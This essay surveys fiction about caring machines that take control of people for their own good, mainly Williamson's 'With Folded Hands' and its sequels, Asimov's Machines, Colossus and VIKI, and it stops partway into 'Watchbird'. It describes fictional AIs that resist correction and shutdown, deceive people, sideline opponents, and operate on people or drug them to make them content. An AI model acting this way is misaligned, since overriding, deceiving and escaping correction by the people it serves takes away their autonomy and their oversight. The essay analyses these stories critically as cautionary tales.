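# Fiction about caring machines that take away human freedom, from "With Folded Hands" onward

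## What these stories are and how they began

Since the early twentieth century, science fiction writers have told stories about machines that harm people by looking after them. The machine follows its instructions to care for people, and it is so powerful that nobody can refuse the care. People end up safe, content, or both, but without a life of their own, because the machine does their work and makes their decisions. The best-known example is "With Folded Hands" by the American writer Jack Williamson, published in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction. Its robots, under orders "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm", leave people nothing to do.

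A *caretaker machine* is a fictional machine that holds power over people and uses it for their good, as its instructions define it. It may be a robot, a computer that runs an economy, or a program with control over matter. A robot butler that the family can send away does not qualify, because it has no power over them, and neither does a computer that rules for its own benefit. The people in these stories usually have a different idea of their own good, and the plot comes from that conflict.

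### Rebellion and indifference

The best-known story about dangerous robots is probably the one about rebellion, in which artificial servants turn on their makers. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has this plot. The word comes from the Czech for statute labour, a sign, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*, that Čapek had slavery, class and social revolution in mind. Magazine writers continued to use the plot. In Harl Vincent's "Rex" (1934), a robot conquers the world and is about to remake people in the image of robots when his regime falls.

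Obedience does not protect people from a caretaker machine, because the machine is already doing what its makers told it to do. It is the obvious remedy only for robots that rebel. *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), an essay comparing Williamson with Isaac Asimov, says the fear in "With Folded Hands" is of robots whose eagerness to help and protect makes them "a subtler threat" than the old kind.

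In the plot about indifference, the machine has a goal that has nothing to do with people, and it destroys them because they are in the way or made of something useful. The standard example comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything within reach into them, including its makers.

Indifference and misguided care overlap more than they seem to. A machine whose only goal is to keep people safe attends closely to their safety but is as indifferent to their ambitions as the paperclip maker. Unlike the paperclip maker's, its goal requires living people, so it keeps them alive and watches over them, and it can truthfully tell them that everything it does is for their sake. This makes it harder to fight. Some characters in the stories never want to fight it, and they are not always clearly wrong.

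### A carer who must prevent falls

A few terms from ethics and AI research help analyze these stories, and one ordinary case can explain them. Suppose a hospital assigns a carer to an elderly patient with a single order, to make sure the patient never falls, and the carer keeps the patient in bed.

The order is the *directive*, the instruction or goal that a fictional machine's makers built it to carry out. The number of falls is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what people want. The hospital wants the patient to get well and go home, which is harder to measure than falls.

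A human carer would probably bend the order a little, out of common sense or pity, but an *optimizer*, a system that searches for whatever action scores highest on a fixed goal, would not. Suppose each walk down the corridor carries a risk *p* of a fall, so that *n* walks bring *np* falls on average. Because the goal counts only falls and not what the walks are worth to the patient, the best value of *n* is zero whenever *p* is above zero. A walking frame or a handrail makes *p* smaller but doesn't change that answer.

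Now the patient says that she wants to look out of the window and accepts the risk, but the carer stops her. This is *paternalism*, which means overriding or steering a person's choice for that person's own good. Plenty of decent care is paternalistic, as when a nurse holds a delirious man back from the stairs, so calling the carer paternalistic does not by itself mean that the carer is wrong. Finally, *alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value, and the carer in this example is badly aligned even though it is obedient and conscientious.

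Hospitals have a milder form of this problem. The US public health insurance programmes no longer pay hospitals for falls that cause injury. King (2020), in *Perceptions of Care Among Older Adults Identified as Fall Risk During a Hospital Stay*, names restricting patients' movement as one common response to this pressure. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults*, a research review from 2024, mentions simple methods such as warning bracelets, advice to stay in bed and less time on the toilet. All of these offer some protection against falls but can leave patients less able to look after themselves.

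Keeping patients still to prevent falls can make later falls more likely. *Frailty and deconditioning on the acute take* (Arun and Lewis, 2026) explains that patients who lie still lose muscle and balance, which raises their risk of falling again. It cites a finding that hospital patients spend 83% of their time in bed and another 12% in a chair. *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults* (Nicoli, Silva and colleagues, 2025) reports that older patients with acute illnesses take an average of 728 steps a day, while the recommended minimum is 4,600. Illness itself and an old habit of prescribing bed rest must account for a good part of this, so the figures do not measure the effect of fall prevention alone. Drawing on the nursing literature, Nicoli and colleagues propose a wider goal, "safe mobility", which covers preventing harm from falls but also includes active movement and preventing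 harm from lying still, both of which a count of falls leaves out.

On a hospital ward, the mistake may be noticed because weakened patients get up anyway and fall, or go home late, and somebody asks why. A caretaker machine in fiction has no discharge date to meet and enough power to keep the patient in bed for good, so there are no falls or late discharges to reveal the mistake.

### What a reader of 1947 already knew

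Williamson's first readers had seen most of the story's elements in earlier fiction. In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) described humanity living underground in single rooms with a button for every need. A 1928 story by David H. Keller in *Amazing Stories* featured a mechanical nurse that was a willing servant but a poor substitute for a mother.

John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) came closer to Williamson's ending, although its machines exist to help people and forbid them nothing. In the story's twenty-sixth century, thinking machines easily do all the productive work. The narrator, itself a machine, calls most people "quite useless". They spend their time on games, athletics and mock battles, while a few still explore other planets or do science. The population falls from nearly ten billion in 2100 to two million by 2500, which leaves one person for every five thousand.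 The narrator does not explain the decline and does not seem to think it needs explaining.

Campbell doesn't blame the machines for humanity's decline, though readers who come to the story after Williamson will be inclined to, because people first grow idle and then dwindle in number. At the end of *The Last Evolution* (Project Gutenberg), invaders from another star wipe out humanity with a beam that kills everything living. The machines fight hard to save their makers, but they work out a shield too late and have only enough power to cover two people. One of the two, a scientist called Roal, reflects that man was always a parasite and that it is better he should go. The machines promise to carry on in humanity's name, and their descendants send the invaders home unharmed. Campbell was writing about idle, useless humans and kindly machines fifteen years before "With Folded Hands", but his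 machines never override anyone, and he presents their succession as sad but proper.

Campbell influenced what came next chiefly as an editor. By the 1940s he was running *Astounding*, where he published both Asimov and Williamson. Friendly robots had become ordinary in the magazines by then; in Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" (1938) a man marries one. Asimov said he was writing against a "Frankenstein complex", a superstitious dread of robots, although SF Encyclopedia finds little evidence of it in the robot stories of around 1940. His own contribution was to present robots' friendliness as something engineers had designed into them. In a 1980 essay quoted by Inside Science, he recalled wanting robots that were sympathetic "because they couldn't help it" and that met safety standards like any other machine.

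The standards were the Three Laws of Robotics. Asimov credited their wording to Campbell and to a conversation in December 1940, while Campbell thought they were already implicit in Asimov's stories. SF Encyclopedia's *Laws of Robotics* dates the first appearance of the First Law to "Liar!" in May 1941 and that of the full set to "Runaround" in March 1942. In order of rank, they are:

1. A robot may not hurt a person "or, through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm".
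2. It must do what people tell it to do, unless their orders conflict with the First Law.
3. It must keep itself in existence, so far as the First and Second Laws permit.

In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), the laws act as pressures of different strengths inside a robot's brain. On Mercury, an engineer casually orders a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, so the Second Law has only a weak effect. The manufacturer has strengthened Speedy's Third Law because he is as expensive as a battleship. Near the selenium pool, danger pushes him back while the order draws him on, and he runs in circles where the two balance. The men need the selenium to keep their station cool, and without it they face a slow death from the heat. One of them finally walks out into the sunlight until his life is in danger, and Speedy rescues him because the First Law outranks everything else.

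The First Law's clause about inaction saves the man, and it makes the law much more than a ban on violence. A robot could obey such a ban by standing still, but the clause gives it a permanent duty to step in when people might come to harm. The law sets no lower limit on how slight or unlikely that harm may be. Obedience ranks below the First Law, so an order to go away no longer binds the robot once it expects an injury. Asimov traced the clause to a satirical couplet by the Victorian poet Arthur Hugh Clough: "Thou shalt not kill, but needst not strive / officiously to keep alive." Asimov's robots do have to strive to keep people alive, and "officiously" fairly describes how Williamson's robots do it.

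Asimov himself had noticed the difficulty in "Little Lost Robot" (*Astounding*, March 1947), where robots keep rushing to rescue people from doses of radiation too small to hurt them. Their makers respond by removing the rule against allowing harm through inaction from some models. Williamson's "With Folded Hands" appeared four months later, and its robots have the full duty to protect people. Stoddard argues that the robots' brief motto and Asimov's Three Laws make the same basic assumptions. In an appreciation for the 2018 Prometheus Hall of Fame award, Stoddard presents the story as an example of how writers in the genre often answer earlier stories with new ones.

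SF Encyclopedia attributes the darker robot stories after 1945 to a new suspicion of technology that followed the atomic bomb. The suspicion was not universal. Campbell's editorial in the July 1947 issue of Astounding Science Fiction, "Too Perfect Plastic", is a cheerful piece about Teflon, which the Manhattan Project had used for gaskets. It describes a material so resistant to everything that manufacturers could hardly mould it.

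### How the care goes wrong

Later writers found several ways that care can become captivity, and the example of the patient in the hospital bed helps distinguish them. One is unlimited protection, where the carer keeps her in bed because it won't allow even the smallest risk, whatever she wants. Williamson's robots work this way.

A machine can also come to apply its rules more broadly. A caring machine with a duty to keep a patient from harm may notice that harm comes from understaffing, that understaffing comes from tight budgets, and that politicians set those budgets. It may end up governing the country, while sincerely trying to do its duty at each step. Asimov took his robots in this direction in later stories.

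If a machine's target is a happy patient or an orderly ward, the quickest way to reach it may be to change the patient. The machine can drug her or carefully choose what she hears, which raises the score without changing her circumstances. Other machines grant wishes within a constraint, so the patient can have any meal, company or landscape she can imagine, as long as she never leaves the bed.

A carer can make someone dependent without forbidding anything. If the carer brings everything to a woman's bedside, she stops getting up because she has no reason to. After some months her legs no longer hold her, and she cannot reach the door when the carer fails to come one morning.

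## Protection without limit: Williamson's humanoids

"With Folded Hands" follows Underhill, a small-town salesman, from the afternoon he finds a humanoid shop on his way home to the moment he assures one of the machines that he is perfectly happy, because he is terrified of what it will do if he isn't. The humanoids take over the town of Two Rivers in small steps, most of them legal and a few very welcome at first. By the end they no longer need the permission they asked for early on. The anthologist Sam Moskowitz reprinted the story in full in *Doorway Into Time*.

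### From free trial to eviction

Underhill sells androids, big, clumsy household machines that will set a table if their owner gives the order slowly enough. He owes the bank money and can't pay for a shipment that is on its way. Then a gleaming building appears on a vacant block, staffed by small black machines that know his name. They offer him a free home trial and give him a booklet of before-and-after pictures, in which a woman leaves a typewriter for the beach and a factory machine for a dance floor. He crumples up the booklet, but he can see that the advertising will work.

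The next morning a humanoid is waiting at Underhill's office with a document for him to sign. It would transfer everything he owns to the Humanoid Institute in exchange for the machines' service. Underhill replies that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself. The humanoid tells him this is impossible under the Prime Directive, because people no longer need to take care of themselves. It adds that the Institute has found such transfers the most efficient way to wind up private businesses.

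Underhill refuses, and in the text that Moskowitz reprints he never signs. His refusal hardly slows anything down, because everyone around him accepts. One of his salesmen quits that day after his own new humanoid tells him that he doesn't have to work. A customer wants her money back for an android that works as promised, because she has seen something better. The bank, which has just received a very large deposit from the Institute, refuses Underhill any more credit. Nobody has forced any of these people, and each has a sensible reason.

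Driving home in a rage, he runs a stop light, and a humanoid temporarily helping the police pulls him over. It has no interest in punishing him. It explains that driving is too dangerous for human beings, so every car will soon have a humanoid driver. Once every person is under complete supervision, it adds, the town will need no police.

At home Underhill finds another humanoid, which has cleaned the house, given his daughter a music lesson and done his wife Aurora's hair. He orders it out, but it answers that Aurora accepted the trial and that it can leave only if she asks it to. She doesn't, and after the most elaborate dinner he can remember, Underhill tries to persuade her to send it away but gives in at the first sign of tears.

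Underhill tries to stay in business by selling toys, but the humanoids give toys away. When the bank moves to bankrupt him, the case takes only days because the judges and lawyers all have humanoid assistants. He watches a humanoid drive a bulldozer into the walls of his agency. The court lets him keep his house and his car.

### Doors without knobs

Underhill has little control over his own house any more. While he sleeps one night, the humanoids lift off the roof and add a second storey. The new doors have no knobs. When he asks for some so that he can get into the bathroom by himself, a humanoid tells him that people don't need to open doors. Earlier in the story, he happily mended the kitchen screen door with a hammer and nails. Now he can't turn on a tap, because somebody might try to drown, or open a window, because somebody might fall or jump.

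The humanoids give a reason for nearly every ban, and most of the reasons are true. Darts and archery sets can injure people. Stoves are hot, and wooden building blocks are hard and have splinters. The humanoids stop Aurora from cooking, doing needlework and driving. When she turns to novels, they take those too, because the novels deal with unhappy people in dangerous situations. They take away her sweets because even slight overweight shortens life. Her ten-year-old son Frank loses his football, boxing gloves, pocketknife and skates. When he runs away, a humanoid recognises him on the road and brings him back to school.

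His eleven-year-old sister, Gay, gives up the violin, though nobody has banned it and the humanoids have been teaching her very well. She had dreamed of being a great musician, but she stops because she could never be as good as they are, however hard she tried. "It just isn't any use," she tells her father. A looser safety rule would let Frank play football again, but it wouldn't help Gay or save her father's business.

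On its first day in the house, the humanoid is ready to leave if Aurora asks. Later, when she asks in tears whether they can't get rid of the humanoids for good, the same one, standing beside Underhill, replies that it will serve all men forever.

### The man who built them

Aurora's lodger, a sick old man called Sledge, lives in the shabby flat over the garage, which the humanoids never enter. He eventually tells Underhill why. Sixty years earlier he taught atomic theory at a small college on a planet called Wing IV. He discovered a new force, rhodomagnetism, and published the mathematics before he understood that it could make heavy elements explode. Scientists abroad worked it out too. The war that followed lasted less than a year and killed most of the life on the planet. Sledge survived underground, where he was designing military robots. Out of guilt he then built the humanoids to clear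 the ruins and save people from themselves. A single mechanical brain, the Central, controls them all.

The result pleased Sledge for a long time. He helped plan how the humanoids should introduce themselves to new worlds with the least opposition, so he may be partly responsible for the free trial that ruined Underhill. He changed his mind after a stranger fought his way to the Central and tried to shoot him. The humanoids took the man away and operated on him. When Sledge next saw him, the man was lying in bed with a silly grin, very happy, with no memory of the attack. The humanoids mentioned that many people had needed brain surgery, drugs or hypnosis to be happy under the Prime Directive.

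Sledge toured the planet and found people living in what he calls "a highly efficient jail". The humanoids had banned most active sports as too dangerous, and science because laboratories can produce dangerous things. They supervised sex and kept anything lethal out of reach. When Sledge went back to change the directive, they put him on a ship and told him never to return.

For nearly fifty years Sledge has moved from world to world ahead of the humanoids. In the garage flat he is building a device that should destroy the Central from 109 light-years away by turning the hydrogen in Wing IV's seas into helium. Underhill makes the missing parts with tools from his basement, which the two men rescue just before the humanoids can throw them away. They switch the device on and wait for the humanoids working on a roof across the alley to stop, but the humanoids carry on building.

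Then a humanoid breaks the lock and disconnects the device. It explains politely that the humanoids have always known about the project and that the Central has a shield against it. They let Sledge finish because their power stations depend on a limited supply of heavy metals, and his invention will give them unlimited energy to serve people forever, on every world of every star. Sledge had counted on the humanoids not being creative, and he was apparently right, but they simply waited for him to do the inventing.

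Sledge collapses and accepts their care. The next day Underhill finds him in hospital with a bandaged head, pink, cheerful and full of admiration for whoever designed the humanoids. A humanoid at his bedside says they have removed a benign brain tumour that had made him imagine he had created them. Underhill knows this is a lie, and the reader can confirm it, because the humanoid that disconnected the device told Sledge that its senses were now keener than he had made them.

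The humanoid driving Underhill home notices that he is shaking and asks whether he is unwell. Underhill replies that he has just found out how happy he is and that the humanoid won't have to operate on him. The story ends with his hands folded on his knees.

### Serve, obey, guard

The Prime Directive requires the humanoids to *serve*, *obey* and *guard* people, but it has no rule for choosing between these duties when they conflict. Often there is no conflict, as when Underhill tells a humanoid to call a doctor for Sledge and it agrees at once.

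The humanoids put service above obedience. They take *serve* to mean doing every task, so a man who wants to open his own door is asking for less service than they exist to provide, and they refuse him. They put guarding people from harm above both. Bringing Aurora a sweet would serve and obey her, but they refuse because it might shorten her life very slightly.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that ranking. Suppose a woman values driving herself along the coast at $20, and the drive adds a 1 in 20 million risk that she dies. One possible rule always minimises harm first and considers other things only to break ties. Like the hospital carer whose orders take only falls into account, this rule would forbid the drive, even if it were worth $20,000 to her.

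Another rule prices a death at $10 million. An added risk of 1 in 20 million then costs 50 cents, so the rule allows a drive worth $20. It would forbid the drive only if the risk rose above 1 in 500,000. In general, the rule picks the action with the highest *v* − *Dr*, where *v* is what the action is worth, *r* is the risk of death and *D* is the price of a death. The larger *D* is, the more closely this rule resembles the one that puts avoiding harm first, and the humanoids act as if *D* were infinite.

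The humanoids could object that they look after whole worlds. If people take 20 million such drives a day, about one driver a day will die, and the Central can't treat that death as a remote possibility, as each driver can. But those drives are also worth $400 million to the people who take them. The total risk and the total pleasure both grow with the number of drives, so the comparison has the same result as it does for a single drive.

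The humanoids' better argument is that they can offer a substitute. If the woman only wants to get to the coast, a humanoid can drive her there more safely, which is the better choice under both rules. The $20 therefore has to be what she would pay to do the driving herself. Most of the Underhills' losses are like this. They still have meals and music, often better than before, but they no longer make any of it, so a machine that recorded only the results would not detect the loss.

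Pricing would not make the woman free, though, because that rule would forbid a drive worth only 30 cents to her, whatever she wanted. When Sledge tried to amend the directive, he instead wanted people to be able "to risk their lives if they pleased, to choose and take the consequences". Even this would need a clause about bystanders, since a careless driver can kill a pedestrian who never chose the risk, but Sledge never drafted one.

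The humanoids aren't entirely consistent about putting harm prevention first. They ration alcohol when they could ban it, only disapprove of nicotine, and let people walk in the park under observation. Perhaps they expect a total ban to cause trouble, or perhaps Williamson didn't work the rule out in detail. But when they explain their bans to the Underhills, they talk about splinters and life expectancy, never about what the banned things were worth to their owners.

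### Why nobody can correct it

Sledge had good reasons to make the directive permanent. His discovery had just wrecked a planet. Politicians and military adventurers wanted unrestricted robots to loot other worlds, and he had to go into hiding to finish his own robots. If he could rewrite the directive, so could anyone who captured him. He therefore based the Central's circuits on the directive and designed the whole system to resist human interference.

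The Central cannot distinguish a warlord who wants robots that kill from an inventor who wants to let children play football, because both are tampering with the directive. Sledge had exempted himself, so no humanoid could touch him or limit his freedom unless he asked. The exemption held until he reached for the relays that contained the directive. Then the humanoids overpowered him and told him he had become as dangerous as any other man.

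The scene with the failed weapon shows that the humanoids rank Sledge's exemption below protecting the Central but above protecting him. While the device threatens the Central, they ignore his orders. Once the threat is over, the exemption applies again, so when he falls to the floor struggling for breath, the nearest humanoid stands still and tells Underhill that it cannot help or hinder Mr Sledge in any way. Although the humanoids were built to guard men from harm, it leaves their maker gasping until he whispers that he gives up his immunity.

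People often find the mistakes in a rule by watching what it does, as Sledge did with his Prime Directive when he toured the planet. If a law had the same mistake, somebody could amend it and end the damage, but nobody can amend the Prime Directive. People therefore lose their freedom indefinitely, and more people lose it each time the humanoids reach another planet.

Resistance makes things worse. The stranger who came to shoot Sledge hid behind a rhodomagnetic screen, and the humanoids learned about such screens from him. They also took his attack as proof that their defences were too weak, and prepared to move everyone off Wing IV. Sledge later published his science on several other worlds so that people could defend themselves, but the humanoids always arrived before anyone was ready. They came because they considered people who could split heavy atoms especially in need of protection.

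Stoddard points out that the humanoids' motto does not explicitly mention self-preservation, the third of Asimov's Three Laws. It hardly needs to, because guarding people comes to include guarding the Central, without which the humanoids can't guard anybody.

### Surgery as the answer to complaint

Sledge built the humanoids to make people happy as well as safe, but the safety measures soon make people miserable. The humanoids can't relax the measures, so they operate on people to change them. This is *engineered contentment*, which means making people satisfied by altering their minds or surroundings to suit the machine's goal. According to Stoddard, the operations remove the impulse to rebel and even the memory of having rebelled.

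The humanoids claim that they cannot injure anyone except to prevent a greater injury to somebody else. They evidently don't count this surgery as an injury, because they treat the wish to be rid of them as an illness. One of them tells Underhill that he lacks "discrimination of good and evil", and cites his attempt to break the Prime Directive as proof. This reasoning lets them dismiss any complaint about the directive, since they take the complaint itself as evidence of unsound judgement.

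The threat of surgery also makes the humanoids' own evidence unreliable. The humanoids tell Underhill that others have protested, but only at first, and that humanoids now know how to make all men happy. This may well be an accurate record of what people report. But because an unhappy person faces an operation, people who like the new life give the same answer as people who have had the surgery and people who are pretending, as Underhill is. Reported happiness was a proxy for a good life, and it no longer measures anything. Williamson doesn't reveal whether the humanoid in the car believes Underhill, but it probably isn't easy to fool, since it has just noticed him shivering and humanoids can read the business cards inside a man's case.

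The humanoids have a stronger case than Underhill or Sledge admits. Sledge thought they had ended war, crime and poverty, and nothing in the story suggests he was wrong about that. He claims to have found that futility is worse than war, crime, want and death, but most of the people on Wing IV who could have disputed this had died in the war he helped to cause. The salesman who quit on the first day seemed content to stop working, and Williamson never returns to him. A reader can agree that Underhill's life has become unbearable and still doubt that it is worse than the war on Wing IV.

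### The bomb and the crib

Williamson recalled writing the story immediately after the Second World War, when people had begun to fear the atomic bomb. He said in the mid-1980s, in conversations published in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (McCaffery, 1991), that the story came from a general feeling that inventions made with the best intentions might turn out disastrously.

Williamson's plot grew out of a story fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion was immune to radiation and extremes of temperature. Rereading it, he saw how inferior people were to such a machine in many ways, and he wrote down the theme that the perfect machine would prove to be "perfectly destructive". In 1947, Astounding Science Fiction ran the story under a line with a slightly different idea, that to serve and obey mankind was good but that to protect was to destroy. The magazine's line fits Frank's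 football and Aurora's needles. Williamson's theme covers more of the story, because Gay gives up the violin when the machines play it perfectly, which has nothing to do with protecting her.

Williamson also traced the story to his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of northern Mexico, in a house with curtains instead of doors. His mother was afraid of scorpions, kidnappers and mountain lions. His father built a crib, and she apparently kept him in it too long, when he needed to get out and crawl. He felt trapped by people he loved and so couldn't hate. Williamson believed this left him with a deep distrust of "benevolent protection", which became the main emotion of the humanoid stories.

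Williamson was in his seventies when he gave this interpretation of things that happened before he was three, and he must have learned much of it from his family. McCaffery also prompted it by suggesting that the story was about a child rebelling against a protective mother. Williamson had spent two years in psychoanalysis and was used to reading his fiction that way. Nobody can prove that the crib led to the humanoids, but it is a good example of protection going wrong. In some ways it is better than the examples in the story, because the scorpions on the mud floor were a serious danger. Building a crib was sensible, but the child was kept in it too long.

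McCaffery suggested that the humanoids could stand for anything protective that ends up restricting people, from a seat belt to a government, and Williamson agreed. The title of Stoddard's appreciation for the Libertarian Futurist Society refers to the tyranny of "benevolence". Williamson's own views were more mixed. He valued individual freedom and expected, with regret, that it would disappear within a century or so. But he also told McCaffery that Western societies had exaggerated it and that total freedom could be as destructive as total control. He was not against machines either, and he thought people had become too pessimistic about technology.

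### The sequels

Williamson wrote "With Folded Hands" without consulting Campbell, his editor. Campbell accepted it and suggested he look into the work of Joseph Rhine, who was studying psychic phenomena at Duke University. Campbell liked the idea that people might develop psychic powers. Williamson read a couple of Rhine's books and told McCaffery that they had halfway persuaded him for a few days.

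The sequel, "...And Searching Mind", ran in *Astounding* from March to May 1948 and came out as a book, *The Humanoids*, in 1949. It takes place on another planet about ninety years later. The hero, called Claypool in the magazine and Clay Forester in the book, is a physicist in charge of a secret weapon. The humanoids arrive and impose the familiar bans. When his wife Ruth complains of boredom, they give her a drug called euphoride that wipes her mind and leaves her happy. Forester joins a group of rebels with psychic powers. He and one of the rebels, a girl who can teleport, set out for Wing IV to change or remove the Prime Directive.

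The humanoids win at the end of the novel, although McCaffery assumed in a question to Williamson that psychic powers defeat them, and some summaries contain the same error. Forester acquires the power to reshape matter with his mind, but it doesn't work for destructive or hateful purposes. Meanwhile the humanoids, with help from a human ally, Frank Ironsmith, have almost finished a new brain that runs on psychic forces. They alter Forester's mind against his will, and he wakes thirty years later with no desire to resist. The rebels' leader now shares his enthusiasm for the humanoids. The girl is leaving for the Andromeda galaxy to choose planets where people and humanoids can settle.

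Readers disagree about whether Forester's conversion is a defeat or a cure. Williamson told McCaffery that he had planned a tragic ending, seen by people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy, but conceded that it came out ambiguous. He had reviews from perhaps fifty newspapers, and no two read it the same way. Kirkus Reviews' *The Humanoids*, a review of a 1996 edition that includes both works, describes the novel as more hopeful than the original story. Astounding Science Fiction (1948) went much further in its introductory blurb, telling readers that folded hands were "precisely what man needed", though he hated it.

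The opening of the serial gives this view some support. Claypool, the hero, is famous and too busy with military work to spend much time with his wife, Ruth. Ironsmith is a clerk who rides a rusty bicycle, never seems to worry, and does six times as much work as the whole staff before him. Ruth went out with Ironsmith before she married Claypool, and by the end of the novel she has left Claypool for him. Ironsmith, who later becomes an ally of the humanoids, is easily the more likeable of the two men, so a reader could conclude that Claypool's resistance to them was part of what was wrong with him.

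But the humanoids convert Forester by force, as they did Sledge. In "With Folded Hands", Underhill visits the hospital and can compare the cheerful patient with the man he worked beside, so readers know what the surgeons took out. Nobody at the end of the novel can make that comparison for Forester. The people around him are allies of the humanoids or former rebels who have had the same treatment, and his contentment is poor evidence, since the treatment produced it. The tragic reading seems safer, though the reviewers' disagreement is understandable.

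Three decades later, Williamson returned to the problem in *The Humanoid Touch* (1980). He told McCaffery that he had tried to work out an alternative in that book. He also spent a long time on a *Star Trek* script based on the original story. Gene Roddenberry, the programme's creator, liked the script, but the network turned it down. "With Folded Hands" was still Williamson's favourite of his own works because it had come out exactly as he wanted.

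## Rules that grow from protecting people to governing them

Williamson's humanoids had orders broad enough to let them run a planet from the day Sledge switched them on. Other fictional machines start with a narrower job, such as steadying an economy or stopping murders, and end up controlling far more than anyone intended. Sometimes the machine moves from protecting each person to protecting humanity as a whole, then concludes that certain people are obstacles. In other stories, it learns as it works and keeps finding more things it must prevent.

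### The Machines' small mistakes

Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (*Astounding*, June 1950) is set about a century in the future. Four enormous computers called the Machines, one for each region, direct the world's economy. They count as robots, so the Three Laws bind them. Famine, unemployment and war are over. People follow the Machines' advice because it works, though nobody forces them to.

Then small things start to go wrong. World Steel makes 20,000 tons too much, the Mexican Canal falls two months behind schedule, and the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain produce less than they should. Stephen Byerley, who heads the world government, fears that these problems will make people lose faith in the Machines and go back to war.

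Nobody can check the Machines for Byerley. Mathematicians designed an artificial brain and used it to design a more complicated one, and after ten such steps no human could follow the result. When Byerley asks a Machine to explain the surplus steel, it replies, "The matter admits of no explanation."

So he tours the regions and hears about people who have recently done badly. In the East, a man called Vrasayana lost his iodine plant after a more efficient one opened in the same city. Oddly, the Machine had never warned him to modernise. In the Tropics, an engineer called Villafranca resigned from the canal project after a cave-in. The Machine found a mistake in his figures, but he insisted that he had followed its advice and that its answer had been different the first time.

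Both men belong to the Society for Humanity, which opposes the Machines. So do five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men behind the company that ran the mercury mines. Byerley concludes that the Society's members are trying to discredit the Machines by deliberately ignoring their advice. He plans to outlaw the Society and make applicants for executive and technical posts swear that they don't belong to it. He admits that this will infringe some civil liberties.

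Susan Calvin, the leading expert on how robots think, corrects him. She explains that the Machines are making the mistakes deliberately, to remove their opponents from positions where they could do harm.

She argues that disobedience could not have caused the trouble, because a Machine treats an executive's habit of disobeying as one more piece of data. If the world needs 110,000 tons of steel and a director always makes 10% more than the Machine advises, the Machine can advise 100,000 tons and get the right amount. If the Machine can correct for disobedience this way, it must have allowed the surplus at World Steel.

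### From each person to all of humanity

Calvin's explanation starts with a change to the First Law. Because the Machines work for everybody, they may not harm humanity as a whole or, through inaction, allow it to come to harm. Economic disruption harms humanity most, and its most likely future cause is the destruction of the Machines. The First Law therefore requires them to put self-preservation first, although it ranks last in the Three Laws, and to take away their opponents' power to get rid of them.

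The original law forbids a robot to harm any individual, so a robot may not ruin Vrasayana, however many other people would gain. The new version requires the smallest possible total harm, so a Machine may ruin him if that spares others more harm than it causes him.

The old law was already pushing the Machines towards this change. A robot nursemaid minding one child can usually prevent all harm, but a Machine that runs an economy can't. If it lets the better iodine plant open, Vrasayana suffers, and if it doesn't, people pay more for something they need to stay healthy. The First Law also forbids harm through inaction, so the Machine breaks it either way. It needs some way to compare one person's harm with another's, and the obvious one is to add them up. Calvin believes that part of the old protection survives, because a Machine can harm a person only minimally, and only to save a greater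 number.

Asimov gave the idea a name 35 years later in *Robots and Empire* (1985). Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, work out for themselves a "Zeroth Law", which forbids harm to humanity and outranks the First Law. Giskard, who can read minds, allows a plot that will slowly make the Earth radioactive, because he expects this to drive people out to settle the galaxy. He cannot be sure that he is right, and the doubt destroys his brain. In *Foundation and Earth* (1986), set thousands of years later, Daneel admits that robots can judge injury to a person but could never decide in practice what would injure humanity, which he calls "an abstraction".

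### Colossus and VIKI

Colossus, the computer in D. F. Jones's 1966 novel of that name, announces its rule to the whole world, whereas the Machines work so quietly that only Calvin suspects them. Colossus's makers built it to react automatically to a nuclear attack on the United States of North America, according to *The Colossus Trilogy by D. F. Jones* (Dellinger, 2019). In the 1970 film, Colossus describes its job more broadly: "The object in constructing me was to prevent war" (quoted in RetroZap's *Colossus*). Preventing war takes more than the sensors and missiles needed to respond to an attack, because it requires control of everyone who might start one. Colossus regards humanity as the main source of war, as Strange Horizons points out.

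In the film, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, Colossus discovers a similar Soviet computer, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. When both governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored, and one missile destroys a Russian town. The two computers then work together. They order the execution of Guardian's designer and of two technicians who try to sabotage Colossus, and they blow up missile sites in both countries as punishment. In its closing speech, Colossus says it has killed thousands to "prevent the death of millions later on". It promises to solve famine, overpopulation and disease, and dismisses freedom as an illusion.

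People can object to Colossus, but their objections change nothing. Its designer, Charles Forbin, tells it that he will never love it, and it calmly predicts that he will. His team had made it impossible to switch off so that no enemy could disable it, which is much the same mistake as Sledge's. By the second novel, Dellinger reports, a sect worships Colossus. Forbin and his allies wipe its memory, but then find that it had been preparing for a threat from Mars, and the Martians are now on their way. At the end of the trilogy Colossus is again humanity's guardian until people learn enough to guard themselves, and Jones seems to have come to agree with its forecasts, if not its methods.

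VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot* (2004), starts from the same Three Laws as Asimov's Machines. It concludes that people are a danger to themselves and that it must sacrifice some humans and some freedoms to protect humanity. It sends the latest household robots to enforce a curfew, and people who resist are told they have "been deemed hazardous". A review from the Charlotte Lozier Institute calls VIKI's claim to have a more evolved understanding of the Laws "totalitarian double-speak". But VIKI seems sincere, and the first steps of its reasoning are the ones Calvin admires in the Machines.

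VIKI's robots do more harm to individuals than the Machines do, throttling people where the Machines only demote them. According to the Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *I, Robot*, the film shows a grasp of Asimov's questions about robots but very little understanding of his answers. The curfew supports this judgment, since machines that could arrange for people who stood in their way to lose their jobs would hardly need one.

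People also know whom to fight once VIKI imposes a curfew. The film's version of Calvin, a detective and a robot called Sonny work together to destroy VIKI. Sonny can help because his maker left him free to disregard the Three Laws. The Society for Humanity can't fight back in this way because its members don't know that the Machines are acting against them.

### How the watchbirds learned

In Robert Sheckley's *Watchbird* (*Galaxy*, February 1953), a similar disaster happens without anyone reasoning about humanity as a whole. The watchbirds are small flying machines that patrol American towns and stop murderers with an electric shock. They detect the unusual brain waves and glandular chemicals that most murderers give off just before they kill. Those signs alone would let them stop about 70% of murders. To stop the rest, the makers add circuits that let the watchbirds find new ways of recognising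 murder and share them with each other immediately.

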